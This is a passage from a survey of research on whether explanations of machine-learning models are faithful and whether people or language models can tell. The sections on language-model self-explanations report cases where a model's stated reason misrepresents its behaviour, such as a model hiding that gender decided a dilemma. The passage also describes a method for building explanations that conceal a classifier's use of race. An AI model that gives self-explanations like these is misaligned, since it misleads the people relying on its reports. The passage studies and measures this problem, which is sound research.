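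Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point about explanations of what happens inside language models. If two mechanisms always give the same output in tests, the tests can't show which one the model uses. They think the best available check is to intervene, by changing the internal state that an explanation describes and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their explanation was that the model first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, but it takes a lot of work for each question. It also partly depends on a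 substitute model, trained to imitate the original, from which the researchers took the features.

Whether this gap matters depends on who needs the explanation. If two accounts of the lender's network predict the same decision for every possible applicant, a refused applicant can use either one to learn what to change. A developer who wants to repair the network may need to know which account describes its internal steps. High simulatability on varied inputs is therefore fairly good evidence about which inputs affect the output, but weaker evidence about how the model computes the output from them.

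A low score is also ambiguous, because a faithful explanation can mislead readers who lack the background to interpret it, as happened with Nguyen's email about atheism.

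## Can people tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones?

If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, people can't judge faithfulness, because they never see how the model reached its output. Researchers can test this if they know which explanations are faithful. They can build a model that relies on features they have chosen, or damage a working model and see whether its explanations change.

### An explanation without race or gender

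In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to make people trust a bad model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 facts about each. A classifier labelled a defendant "risky" if it predicted that the person would flee or commit another crime before trial.

The researchers asked 47 law students which facts such a classifier should use. The students clearly wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It was a two-level rule set like MUSE's, so they could read how it worked. It classified 83% of the defendants held back for testing correctly.

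An explanation can leave out race and still match this classifier's predictions, because other facts in the records are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani first prove this for an extreme case in which two features always have the same value. The classifier uses only the second feature and the explanation uses only the first, so the explanation has 100% fidelity but names the wrong feature.

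For ordinary data, they give a limit on how much fidelity the omission can cost. Write a for the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier, and r for the share in which the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with it. Write s for the extra disagreement that comes from also keeping those features out of an explanation of that second model. There is then an explanation without the forbidden features that disagrees with the classifier in at most this share of cases:

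a + 2r + s

The total includes r twice because the proof compares the classifier with the second model once in each direction. If a is 1%, r is 2% and s is 1%, the total is 6%, so readers could get an explanation that has at least 94% fidelity and doesn't mention race.

The researchers changed MUSE so that it could leave out chosen features and favour others, and used it to produce three explanations of the classifier. They then showed 41 of the students either one of these explanations or the classifier's own rules, assigned at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

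| What students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the third explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier. That ratio is imprecise because each group had only about ten people, and the 9.1% who trusted the classifier in one group were a single person out of 11. If one more person in that group had trusted it, the ratio would have been about five. The difference is still much too large to be due to chance, and it appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

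The second explanation was also partly unfaithful, since it used two facts that the classifier ignored. People who saw it still judged the model correctly. Their written reasons confirm that they were reacting to whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and they had nothing to check it against. The fidelity figures wouldn't have helped them either, because the second and third explanations differed by only 0.7 points.

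### Heat-maps of a scrambled network

Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a program to produce misleading explanations, but some widely used heat-maps have a similar fault without anyone intending it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found this with a randomisation check they introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The check replaces a neural network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. A faithful heat-map should then change a great deal.

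The check has two versions. In one, the researchers scramble the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compare each new heat-map with the original. In the other, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it reproduces the shuffled labels for over 95% of those images. This network memorises the labels but does no better than guessing on new images. If a heat-map looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, it can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about the images and their labels.

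Grad-CAM and the plain gradient method passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same heat-maps after the researchers scrambled the weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The heat-maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

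Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, fell in between. With several layers scrambled, the researchers could still make out the bird in their example photograph, but whether a pixel counted for or against the output had become arbitrary. This can happen when a method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
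| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Score, scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

A heat-map that shows only the size of each score would be identical for the two networks, even though both non-zero scores have changed sign. The dark pixels score zero regardless of what the network has learned, so the bright object always stands out.

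The 2018 study had no participants, but its results limit what a preference study can show. People would judge a Guided Backpropagation heat-map much the same if it came from a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that an analyst could mistake Integrated Gradients maps from a network trained on shuffled labels for genuine ones. Someone could test this by showing people one of these maps beside one from a properly trained network and asking which is which.

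Passing the check doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights to seed its random numbers, would give every network a different heat-map and pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new kind of image classifier. The classifier's heat-maps changed a lot after scrambling, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the check can't establish.

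Failing a sanity check isn't always decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heat-maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient method and Guided Backpropagation passed this version. When a photograph contains only one object, a map of its edges and a map of what the classifier used may look alike, so the result depends partly on the images used.

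### Do people find a planted fault?

A faithful heat-map is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the model's outputs and heat-maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound and the others had planted faults.

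| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are median ratings. Participants also rejected a model with a scrambled top layer and one that had to classify breeds it had never learned. When the researchers asked why, most participants cited the wrong breed names. They rarely mentioned the heat-maps, so they could have rejected these models without any explanations.

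People were least sure about the model that relied on the background, which was the real test of the heat-maps. Most said that the heat-map hadn't highlighted the part of the photograph they expected, but some of them didn't treat this as a reason to reject the model and still recommended it.

The heat-maps themselves were probably not to blame. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared its heat-maps with the explanation expected for a network that relies on backgrounds. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

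Heat-maps were less informative about wrong labels. The researchers trained one network with a picture's correct label and another with the wrong one, and the two networks' heat-maps for that picture had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. A tester who looked only at the maps would have had little basis for detecting a wrong label.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the breed names because they know what dogs look like. Someone without medical training couldn't rely on the labels this way when checking a classifier of bone X-rays, and might pay more attention to the heat-maps.

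### A shortcut that nobody mentioned

A tester who suspects that a model relies on backgrounds knows what to look for in a heat-map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the tester has no such suspicion. Their example is an engineer who has to approve a knee X-ray classifier without being told that it recognises arthritis by a hospital's tag in the image.

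The researchers planted three shortcuts in their training images: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a model had learned one, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each shortcut.

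They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned that the model might rely on a shortcut and the other didn't. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's outputs, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the classifier. SmoothGrad gave them a heat-map. TCAV measured how sensitive a class was to a concept, such as stripes, that a user had defined with example pictures. Influence functions listed the training images that most affected an output.

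| Shown to participants | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, but the median ratings are slightly more encouraging. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only the outputs didn't. However, a rating of 3 is neutral, and a model with neutral ratings could still go into use. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rated the faulty model below neutral. People who saw influential training images were equally lukewarm about both models.

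TCAV needed the warning because it tests only the concepts that a user supplies, and an engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag won't collect pictures of it. TCAV also failed to reveal the blurred background in the researchers' automatic tests, even when they supplied blur as a concept.

Heat-maps can also highlight features that the model ignores. The researchers compared each method's maps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the plain gradient method on dog breeds, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when the model ignored it. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have given a person no good reason to think the model was using it.

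*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes an automatic score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. But a program can detect differences that a person would miss, and Nguyen found at most moderate correlations between automatic scores and people's guesses.

### Asking people to rate faithfulness

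These studies asked people about the model, but Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked them about faithfulness itself. Eight participants rated explanations for 100 posts that BERT, a language model, had classified for hate speech. They saw four versions for each post: BERT's label alone, an explanation written by GPT, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores for the words. They rated each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trust on five-point scales, giving 9,600 ratings in total.

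Participants rated all the GPT explanations higher than BERT's label alone on all three scales, by about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. These included explanations that could match BERT's reasoning only by luck, because GPT wrote them without BERT's label. Trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96% to 98% as high as those for correct ones.

The correlation between an explanation's measured faithfulness and participants' ratings of it was below 0.03 in every comparison. Adding SHAP scores raised the ratings by about 0.17 points but didn't help participants tell which explanations were more faithful.

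This result isn't direct evidence that people can't detect faithfulness, because Aziz counted an explanation as faithful if it agreed with the words people had marked as the reasons for a label. Those words were recorded in HateXplain, one of the thesis's data sets. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this practice because it measures agreement with people rather than with BERT.

The result still shows that participants' ratings didn't even follow the words that other people had marked as important. Aziz suggests that fluent writing makes an explanation seem credible, which would fit the placebo studies. But there were only eight raters, so the results may reflect the habits of a few people. The finding about trust doesn't depend on the marked words, since the researcher could compare BERT's label with the correct one.

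### Teaching a model to look sensible

Designers can also make explanations agree with people by training the model to produce such explanations. This is called explanation-guided learning. A person outlines the object in each training image, and training then reduces a total of the form:

error on the labels + λ × mismatch between the heat-map and the outline

The number λ sets how much the outline counts. The hope is that a model with sensible heat-maps will also use sensible evidence.

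Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) tested this with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts that correlated with the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular background or a tint over the whole image. They could then test a model on the clothing alone or the shortcut alone to see which it used.

Training on the heat-maps increased the share of highlighting that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the shortcut no longer matched the clothing. A second approach, which used the same outlines to cut out the background and trained the model on the clothes alone, improved the heat-maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The method that improved the explanations' appearance more therefore did less to change how the model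 worked.

The researchers measured faithfulness separately with an erasure test, and its scores did not track plausibility or accuracy. In one case, a combination of the training methods made a model rely less on the coloured square, classify more accurately and produce heat-maps that focused more on the clothes, but its explanations became less faithful with all six explanation methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues think the special training shifted the heat-maps towards the clothes more than it shifted the model. Before the training, a heat-map that highlighted the square was faithful, even though it looked wrong. Afterwards, the model still partly used the square, but the heat-map highlighted it less.

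The study had no human participants. It measured plausibility by overlap with the outlines, so it can't show which heat-maps people would have chosen. The faithfulness test is also imperfect because, as the researchers say, it measures sensitivity to one particular way of altering the image. The study does show that a designer can't work out faithfulness from the overlap score alone.

### A model that defies expectations

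People predict a model's answers more easily when they would answer the same way. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked whether this affects which explanation method performs best. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "no animals can fly, all birds are animals, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats. Time pressure strengthens the bias, and crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, usually hurry.

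The researchers used two models that answer a question by picking words from a passage. One was good and got about 75% of the questions right. They trained the other to take the last word of the question and pick the first place it appears in the passage. When asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the second model answers "recorded", while a person would answer "9th century".

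The 123 participants predicted the models' answers, either without explanations or with the ten most important words highlighted, as ranked by Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient method. After each prediction, they saw the model's actual answer. Some passages contained an added sentence designed to distract models but not people. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's answer, excluding their first 15 attempts as practice.

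| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, distracting passages | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Odd model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd model, distracting passages | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Integrated Gradients did better with the good model, and the plain gradient did better with the odd one. Most studies test only a good model. A researcher who did that here would have recommended Integrated Gradients, which was worse at revealing unexpected behaviour.

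The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that explanations help. Each percentage comes from roughly 200 answers by about ten people. Even if those answers were independent, Integrated Gradients' five-point lead on ordinary passages could be due to chance. The plain gradient's leads of 11 and 9 points are about as large as the margin of error.

González and colleagues also disagree with Hase and Bansal's practice of hiding explanations during the test. They argue that people can't learn an unfamiliar model from so few examples and will fall back on what they already believe. But if the highlights stay visible, some of the gain may come from choosing among ten highlighted words rather than understanding the rule, because the odd model always answers with a single word.

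### What did the successful participants know?

Without highlights, González and colleagues' participants never worked out the odd model's simple rule, even though they saw its actual answer every time. On ordinary passages, they gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. With plain gradient highlights, they gave the true answer 6% of the time. The highlights showed them where to look, and they could use the model's answers to check whether they had understood.

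Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six law students who hadn't taken part in the main experiment explore the bail classifier with the ordinary version of MUSE. A student could ask how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and MUSE would produce separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, close to the 9.1% among people who had read its actual rules. With six people, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to over 60%, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose which features an explanation must cover.

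They still have to think of the right question. Anyone assessing a bail classifier is likely to ask about race, but few people assessing an X-ray classifier would ask about hospital tags. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the participants who rejected the faulty dog classifier had also received a hint, which TCAV then let them follow up. For heat-maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut and explaining the class that the shortcut points to. Otherwise, the engineer with the knee X-rays could look through hundreds of images without a tag and see nothing suspicious.

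In the husky and wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also chose photographs that exposed the classifier's fault. In ordinary use, people don't choose examples this way, because they don't yet know what the fault is.

In most of these cases, an explanation that was at least partly right helped people find a fault in the model. To catch an unfaithful explanation, people have to compare it with what the model does. The lender's staff, for instance, could show that the income rule is unfaithful by raising a southern applicant's income and running the network again.

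## Can language models write the explanations or replace the human judges?

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including their own, and can replace the people in an explanation study. Both uses are cheap, but much of the apparent success of each comes from knowledge that different models share, so it tells us little about the particular model being explained.

### Testing a fluent reason

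A self-explanation is the reason a language model gives for its own answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find self-explanations convincing, but that it is unclear whether these explanations describe the model accurately. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests this by counterfactual simulation, in which people read a model's answer and explanation and infer how it should answer a related question. The researchers then ask the model that question.

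In one of their items, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it is not. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, yet it misleads the reader about GPT-4. The reader's prediction is scored against GPT-4's second answer, so it doesn't matter how easy it is to buy pork in Casablanca.

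Chen and colleagues had language models write several follow-up questions for each explanation. Crowdworkers decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. This gives two scores:

Precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer / follow-ups with an implied answer

Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. Its generality is low if all six questions are about pork in Morocco, because the reader learns how the model behaves on only one narrow topic.

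Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no factual questions and on choosing which of two replies people had preferred. Precision was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that the models wrote before answering, as step-by-step reasoning, were not substantially more precise than those they wrote afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent people found the explanation, so choosing the most plausible explanations would not have selected the ones that best predicted behaviour. They conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

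As a check, they made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, using questions it had originally answered correctly. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. But a mismatch doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will infer that it would say pigs can too. A model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores would answer no and still be consistent with its explanation.

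### Do self-explanations help to predict a model?

Precision of 80% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because people might predict many of the answers without reading any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that baseline. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, based on seven data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For most of the data sets, each follow-up was a real record that differed from the original in one or two features. Five language models predicted the answers to 7,000 follow-ups, first without the explanations and then with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

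Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a normalised gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had also found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the data set.

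Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The first answer gave readers no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

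However, each model answered each question only once, so any single reversal could be random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests generally overlook this randomness. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen3-32B, and about a seventh for gemma-3-27B-it.

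The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same original answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
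| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations did better in every model family, which they take as evidence that models have some access to how they reach their answers. The advantage is statistically clear but small. Explanations from a different model, with no access to the first model's workings, gave about nine-tenths of the gain. Models that give the same answer probably often rely on similar features, so a sensible reason from one helps to predict another. If so, the explanations are informative for much the same reason that a plausible explanation is often faithful when a classifier reasons as people expect.

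### People gained less than language models

All the predictors in that study were language models. In the "robot" study mentioned earlier, Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
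| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The accuracy figures come from 700 predictions in each round. If these were independent, the margin of error on the two-point gain would be about five points, so the explanations may not have improved accuracy. Participants' confidence rose much more clearly. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

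In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger of two models and 30 for the weaker. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also apparently decline to guess, which would make their accuracy without explanations look low. Even so, an estimate of the benefit to people based on these gains would probably have been far too high.

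### Self-written reasons against attributions in words

A feature attribution can also be written as a sentence, so it can be compared directly with a reason the model writes itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison with three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The task isn't classification, because the answers are phrases from the passage or a statement that it contains no answer. The attribution method altered parts of the passage, measured how the model's output changed, and ranked the parts by their influence. The result was then written out using a fixed template, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

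GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the explanation of that model's first answer. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to or subtracted from the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
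| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its key words, in a template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

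Whether a model's own written reasons beat attributions depends on which kinds are compared. Reasoning written before the answer did best, but a stiffly worded template that quoted one sentence did much better than a reason written after the answer. Rewriting the same attributions as fluent prose added little, possibly because the rewriter had to produce one concise sentence and dropped some of the wording that made the quotation useful.

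Step-by-step reasoning produced a large gain here, but in earlier work Chen and colleagues found no substantial advantage for it, and neither did Hong and Roth in the study with 28 volunteers. The reading task may explain the difference, since reasoning about a passage can bring out facts that help answer other questions about it. For example, one model's reasoning included the fact that a passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the Eastern office.

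Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to each model by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

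### A language model in place of the participant

A language model can also predict what a separate classifier will do. Poché and colleagues' ConSim method, introduced earlier, uses these predictions to compare concept-based explanations, which describe patterns in a classifier's internal activity by the words that most strongly activate them. For example, a classifier that identifies people's occupations from short biographies might have a concept described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" that counts towards "dentist".

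An experiment has three phases:

1. The language model, called the simulator, receives a description of the task. It may also see which concepts matter for each class.
2. It studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without seeing explanations for them.

Some versions leave out the second phase, and others leave out the explanations to provide a baseline. The researchers choose the texts so that the classifier gets half of them right. Scores are comparable only when everything else is the same, so each combination of data, classifier and other settings counts as one vote on which explanation method is better. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini completed 24,560 experiments for about $7. Each experiment had 20 predictions, for a total of roughly 490,000, far more than any of the human studies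 could collect.

### High scores without an explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with four other simulators and added LIME's word scores and written reasons to the comparison. The broad ranking of concept methods stayed the same. But simulators given only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

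When a classifier is usually right, people in human studies can score well by giving the true label, but that strategy would score only 0.5 on this balanced set of ten correct outputs and ten mistakes. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match 14 of the 20 outputs, including at least four of the mistakes. It could still do this without any information about the classifier if both misread the same texts. For example, a biography labelled "physician" may read more like a surgeon's.

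On IMDB film reviews, when given no explanations, the simulators predicted the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier's output only about half the time. The researchers also told the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it, but this generally lowered their scores.

Explanations changed the simulators' accuracy little. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points, while word scores and written reasons added less or nothing. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Among ten attribution methods, LIME scored highest by 0.1 to 0.4 points, but none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. This kind of experiment therefore can't show which attribution method is best, however many predictions it collects.

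The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and marked it as counting against "dentist". Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations.

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but they note that this doesn't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without them. The largest simulators had fewer than 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, so more capable models might use explanations better.

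### When hidden names leak out

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" so that simulators can't use the names to solve the task. A simulator then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations.

To test this remedy, the researchers made up an explanation that only names the class the classifier chose, such as "surgeon". With the real class names visible, this improved scores by only 0.2 points over no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the names hidden, it improved them by 13.8 points, 2.2 more than the best real method. The simulator could learn from the explanation that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself.

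This explanation contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. Real explanations can also reveal the hidden class names. For example, a concept described by "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals which label means "dentist", even if the classifier uses those words in an unexpected way. Part of the advantage of the better concept methods may therefore come from clearer clues to the names. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't help, because synonyms would also reveal them.

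Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes than would occur naturally.
- Include an explanation that only reveals the class name, and don't trust a ranking that it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the experiment with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
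- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The first control needs care because the simulators scored above 0.7 even when half of the outputs were mistakes. Studies still need to measure how simulators score without explanations and test whether an explanation from another source works just as well. Mayne and colleagues ran one such test by swapping explanations between models.

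### Would agreement with people make a model a good judge?

Researchers often defend language models as judges by showing that the models agree with people. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the factual questions, people's kappa with each other was 0.50, compared with 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.34 between GPT-3 and people. On the choices between replies, GPT-4 again agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both kappas were below 0.3.

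In Hong and Roth's study with 28 volunteers, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.2 if chance agreement was 50%. Chen and colleagues used factual questions from the same collection, but they gave people strict rules for deciding what an explanation implied, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers guessed what the robot would answer. A language model may be a better substitute for people who follow written rules than for people who form their own impressions.

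Researchers can check the predictions in these comparisons against the explained model's actual answers, but they have no such check for ratings of how good an explanation seems. If a language model rated explanations of the lender's network and always agreed with the staff, it would wrongly rate the income rule highly, as they do. In the earlier invented example, people chose the faithful explanation in only 20% of the cases where the model used a shortcut. A language model that copied their choices exactly would also be right in only 20% of those cases.

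High agreement would still be useful to someone who wants a cheap estimate of plausibility, but a language model that agreed with people would also repeat their errors. In the LUT study, for example, participants rated GPT's explanations of BERT's outputs above the bare label, even when GPT had written them without seeing that label.

Disagreement with people wouldn't show that a language model is better at recognising faithfulness either. Its ratings might differ only because they favour another style of writing. To find out whether the income rule is faithful, the model would have to test the network on altered applications, as the lender's staff could.
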